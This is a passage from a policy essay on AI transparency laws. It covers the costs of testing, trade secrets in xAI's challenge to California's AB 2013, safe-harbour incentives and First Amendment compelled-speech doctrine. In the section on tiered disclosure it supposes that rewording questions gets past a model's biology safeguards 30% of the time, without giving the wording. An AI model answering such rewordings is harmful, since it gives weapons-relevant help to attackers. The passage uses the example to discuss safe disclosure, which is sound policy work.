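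Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue more generally in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that disclosure works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it properly, and people read it, understand it and use it to make better decisions. They think these conditions are rarely all met because people face far more disclosures than they can absorb. They mainly criticize disclosures to ordinary consumers, such as loan terms and privacy notices. Their argument applies well to a customer choosing a chatbot, but much less to the AI Office, which employs specialists to read the reports.

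Clinical trials are a closer match to AI evaluations, because the company running the study holds the results and may profit from hiding them. A 2007 US law requires sponsors of many drug and device trials to register them on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and to report the results there, generally within a year of completion. Sponsors must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, before anyone knows how it will turn out, so outsiders can see if the results are never reported.

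Compliance with the legal requirement to report clinical trial results has been poor. In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due to report. Only 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all. Commercial sponsors did better than universities and other non-government sponsors. The researchers thought weak enforcement was the likely cause, which suggests that a clear duty with a deadline isn't enough by itself.

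The registry still made it possible to calculate those percentages, which nobody can do for AI evaluations. Uplift studies would be the easiest to register, since they also recruit participants and take time to run. Benchmarks would be harder, because a developer may run thousands of them on unfinished versions of a model, and a law would have to specify which runs count.

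## Costs, secrecy and free speech

A disclosure law could get good evidence from developers and still be a bad law. It might burden small companies more than it helps others, give useful information to rivals or attackers, or punish companies for being candid. In the United States, it might also violate the constitutional protection of free speech.

### What testing and reporting cost

Writing up a test probably takes much less work than running one, since a few sentences are enough to meet many of STREAM's criteria. The heaviest burdens therefore come from laws that require new tests, as the EU's does. Mougan and colleagues write that a test can be intrusive, because testers need access to sensitive parts of the model or interrupt customers' service. They also count the resources needed to build the test and connect it to the company's systems, and the computing, time and staff needed for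 every run.

EU law weighs this burden against what officials learn. If every leading model scores close to 100% on a benchmark, the scores can't distinguish between them, so an order to run it would be hard to justify however little it cost.

Mougan and colleagues think officials should consider the company's size too, because a test that Google would hardly notice could occupy half the staff of a small developer. They would also ask whether the company caused its own difficulty. A developer that leaves two weeks between finishing a model and releasing it has little reason to complain about a four-week test. The EU's precautionary principle favours testing until officials are reasonably confident about the risk, so a small company whose model did alarmingly well on a cheap screening test could still have to pay for an expensive one.

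In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) also worry that badly scoped rules entrench large providers, and they want duties to grow with both the possible harm and the company's resources. The revenue threshold in the US state laws partly does this, but it exempts a start-up that earns $100 million a year from most duties, even if it has raised enough money from investors to train a model with more than 10^26 operations.

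No single threshold works for bias. Raman and colleagues point out that even a simple statistical formula can cause serious discrimination when a lender or employer relies on it. They would consider how severe the harm is, whether people can avoid or contest the system, how many people it affects and which groups it harms. By those criteria, a small firm's software for allocating organ transplants could deserve more scrutiny than a popular chatbot.

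Raman and colleagues suggest that providers that can't afford to research how their design choices affect fairness should disclose more so that outsiders can do the research. This is cheap for the provider, but it works only if outsiders take an interest. Reuel and colleagues found that outsiders had published little about the models of AI21 Labs, a small developer.

Shared reporting tools would help companies of any size. Suppose a company writes separate reports for the EU, California, New York and Illinois. Each takes 300 hours, 200 of them spent on facts common to all four, for a total of 1,200 hours. Recording the common facts once would cut the total to 200 + 4 × 100 = 600 hours. Evaluation Cards could supply part of that record. New York and Illinois already provide for accepting some federal reports in place of their own.

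### Trade secrets

xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, made the secrecy objection in court when it challenged AB 2013, California's training-data law. It argued that publishing a summary of its datasets would destroy its trade secrets, and that the state would be taking its property without compensation. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described its own only in general terms. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, the company had not identified anything specific that set its datasets or cleaning methods apart from competitors'.

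Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without apparent difficulty, and that the law doesn't require model weights, architecture or the full contents of datasets. xAI may have a better argument about timing, because the law also covers systems that developers built and released before it passed, when they had no warning that they would have to describe the data.

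Lawmakers could adopt the judge's approach to vague claims of secrecy. They could require a company that wants to withhold something to tell the regulator exactly what the secret is and how rivals would benefit from it.

Secrecy is a stronger objection to disclosure on some subjects than on others. Raman and colleagues don't currently call for disclosure of pretraining data or fine-tuning strategies, because companies often treat these as proprietary and researchers don't yet have a clear way to interpret them. They do want information about working conditions. A rival would learn very little about how to build a model from a table of data labellers' wages, and an attacker would have no use for it, yet developers publish less about labour than about any other subject.

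### Dangerous details and tiers of disclosure

Some results are dangerous to publish even if they have no commercial value. Suppose testers find that rewording questions in a certain way gets past a model's biology safeguards in 30% of attempts. Officials need to know this, but anyone who learns the wording can use it. The usual answer is to give different readers different amounts of detail.

| Tier | What the company discloses | Who can check it | What the public loses |
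|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Testers got past the safeguards, and whether the company has fixed the problem | Anyone, but only against the company's other statements | The means to repeat the test |
| Confidential report | The 30% rate, the number of attempts and the fix | The regulator's staff | Any way to tell whether officials understood the result or acted on it |
| Inspection on site | The exact wording, with a demonstration | The few inspectors who visit | A full record that exists outside the company |

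When reports are confidential, the public has to trust the regulator as well as the company. If officials read about the 30% rate and did nothing, no journalist or rival expert could point out the mistake. The freedom of information exemptions in New York and Illinois make such a failure harder to discover. A regulator that holds information about every developer's weaknesses also becomes an attractive target for hackers.

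On-site inspection reduces the risk of a leak, but it leaves officials with little to consult later. In a dispute a year after the visit, they might have only their notes, while the company would have the documents.

Lawmakers can recover some accountability without making dangerous information public. They could require the regulator to publish its conclusion and list the categories of information it withheld. They could also set a date for releasing the details, since the wording of an attack is much less dangerous once the developer has fixed the flaw. A fixed date would work less well for training methods, which can stay valuable to rivals for years.

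Information about users needs tiered disclosure to protect the users themselves. Finding out which groups a product serves badly requires knowing which groups its users belong to, and collecting this data could expose noncitizens or gay people to surveillance. Raman and colleagues would restrict such data to auditors and agencies. They suggest that a company publish the general type of personalisation it uses and show each user the specifics of their own case.

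### Reports as evidence against their authors

California is already using OpenAI's own count of incidents against the company in court. A lawyer at another AI company could reasonably conclude that it is safer to count fewer incidents or describe them vaguely.

Suppose a company finds a flaw that would cost it $50 million in damages if a court learned of it. If the company stays silent, there is a 20% chance that someone finds out, so its expected damages are $10 million. If it reports the flaw and this makes the case against it certain to succeed, it pays the full $50 million. Reuel and colleagues propose a safe harbour for developers, separate from the one for outside evaluators, to change this calculation.

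A safe harbour that halved the damages would cut the cost of candour to $25 million, which is still more than silence. The law would also need a fine, F, for concealment. Reporting becomes cheaper when:

0.2 × (50 + F) > 25, so F > $75 million

Without the safe harbour, the fine would have to exceed $200 million. New York's highest penalty is $3 million per violation, so if these numbers were realistic, even a generous safe harbour would do little there. The EU's maximum fine, €600 million for a company with €20 billion in turnover, would be enough with or without a safe harbour.

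A safe harbour might protect negligence as well as honest disclosure. A developer could report that its medical chatbot gives worse advice in one dialect, keep selling it, and claim protection when a patient was harmed. That patient would be worse off than without the law.

A narrower legal protection for developers that report problems would cover only the report. A patient suing the developer couldn't use the report to prove fault, but could still use other evidence, such as conversation logs and internal emails. Lawmakers could also protect the developer only from government fines, or withdraw the protection if the developer doesn't fix the problem by a deadline. Each restriction gives developers less reason to report. Protecting only the report could still hurt a patient who has no other way to learn what the developer knew, so the law would be fairer if it also guaranteed patients access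 to the logs.

### Compelled speech in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. A law that orders a company to publish information about its products regulates the company's speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that the outcome of a challenge often depends on which of three standards the court applies:

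- **Strict scrutiny** is the usual standard for laws that dictate what someone must say. The government has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive.
- **Intermediate scrutiny**, known as the *Central Hudson* test, applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and not be more extensive than necessary.
- **The *Zauderer* standard** comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertising. It allows the government to compel "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures that are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws pass it.

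Courts once reviewed most factual disclosures by businesses under *Zauderer*. But in 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required from crisis pregnancy centres, because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The Court has not overruled *Zauderer*, but judges disagree about its scope, and some would limit it to disclosures that correct misleading advertising.

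A disclosure can be controversial because experts disagree about the science, even if it isn't political. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld a warning about radiation from mobile phones. But courts later blocked cancer warnings about the chemical acrylamide and the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. Experts also disagree about how much AI models help people make weapons, so a compulsory warning on that subject could meet the same objection.

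#### X Corp. v. Bonta

A California law, AB 587, required large social media companies to report on how they moderate content, using categories set by the state. A trial judge allowed it under *Zauderer*. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that the reports were not commercial speech and that the requirement probably failed strict scrutiny. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, the judges objected that companies had to address politically fraught subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. They suggested that a law could still require companies to publish their terms of service and existing moderation policies.

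The case ended with California agreeing to a declaration that the reporting provisions violate the First Amendment and to pay X almost $350,000 in legal fees, according to Courthouse News. Frankfurt Kurnit's *X'ed Out* (2025) dates the final judgment to 4 March 2025.

#### The climate ruling

On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate disclosure laws. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court treated disclosure of companies' own emissions, and of those from the energy they buy, as commercial speech and let the state require it under intermediate scrutiny. Large AI companies now have to report these company-wide figures.

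The court reached the opposite conclusion about emissions by suppliers and customers. Those emissions result from other people's conduct, and companies would have to collect the data from third parties or estimate it. The court also held that compulsory reports on climate-related financial risk probably violate the First Amendment, because companies would have to predict uncertain events and make value judgements on a contested subject.

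These rulings are preliminary, and the cases have gone back to the trial court. The appeals judges split 2–1, and Judge Bennett argued for blocking the emissions law entirely. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), the disagreement could lead to review by a larger panel or the Supreme Court.

#### xAI's challenge

xAI sued over AB 2013 in December 2025, just before the law took effect. On 4 March 2026 Judge Bernal refused to suspend the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the decision. Bernal held that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. xAI had argued that California was trying to influence its models' viewpoints, but Bernal found nothing in the law to support this.

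Bernal was inclined to see the disclosures as factual and uncontroversial, but he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. He concluded that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, but not that it was likely to win. Evidence at trial might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers, or that California required more disclosure than it needed.

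California asked for only a "high-level summary", which protects trade secrets, but a less useful disclosure is harder to justify under *Central Hudson*. Shen and colleagues argue that such summaries are too general to be useful to authors, which could therefore help xAI.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. The judges seemed sceptical of the company's position and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The appeal was still pending in early December, and AB 2013 remains in force.

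Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. The advocates it quotes expect xAI to lose, though they support California in the case. They also worry that the court could rule against xAI but confirm intermediate scrutiny, which would give companies a stronger basis for seeking injunctions against other AI laws. *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, from the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, summarises a brief against xAI's free-speech claim. It argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products.

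### Which AI reports are most exposed

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts, connect them to a product, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view on disputed questions. The table rates the main kinds of AI report against this advice and the Ninth Circuit's rulings. The ratings are estimates because no appeals court has yet decided a case about an AI disclosure law.

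| Report | Closest comparison | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, or electricity the company buys | A company's own emissions, which the court let California require | Low |
| Scores on a specified test | The same | Fairly low |
| Summary of training data | AB 2013, still under appeal | Moderate |
| The company's existing safety framework | Existing moderation policies, which the *X Corp.* judges suggested a law could cover | Moderate |
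| Pay at a labelling contractor, or energy use in a rented data centre | Suppliers' emissions, which the court held California probably can't require | High |
| Whether a model is biased | Reports on hate speech and misinformation | High |
| Assessment of catastrophic risk | Climate-risk reports, which the court blocked | High |

A law's position in this table can depend on its wording. A state could probably require a company to publish its chatbot's error rates on a named test for speakers of two dialects, but it would have more trouble requiring the company to declare whether the chatbot is unfair to either group.

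California could defend SB 53's risk assessment requirement by pointing out that the law lets developers write their own frameworks and asks them to summarise assessments they have already made. That is closer to reporting past events than what the climate law required. But a statement about whether a model might help kill 50 people is still a prediction, and AI risk has become a political dispute. The confidential reports may be safer from a free speech challenge than the published ones because the company doesn't have to address the public, though the rulings described here don't settle this.

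If a court did apply strict scrutiny, preventing mass deaths would surely count as a compelling interest. It would be harder to show that only compulsion would work, because the judges who ruled on climate disclosure treated voluntary reporting as a less restrictive alternative. Evidence that developers leave out important information when disclosure is voluntary would then matter in court as well as in policy debates. New York's law already includes a finding to that effect. Ninth Circuit decisions don't bind the courts that would hear challenges in New York or Illinois, so the three state laws could fare differently.

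The climate judges also suggested that California could regulate emissions directly. For AI, this would mean requiring safeguards or testing models instead of asking companies to describe their risks. Such rules mainly govern what a company does, so the compelled-speech objection would be weaker, but they would intrude on developers far more than a published report does.
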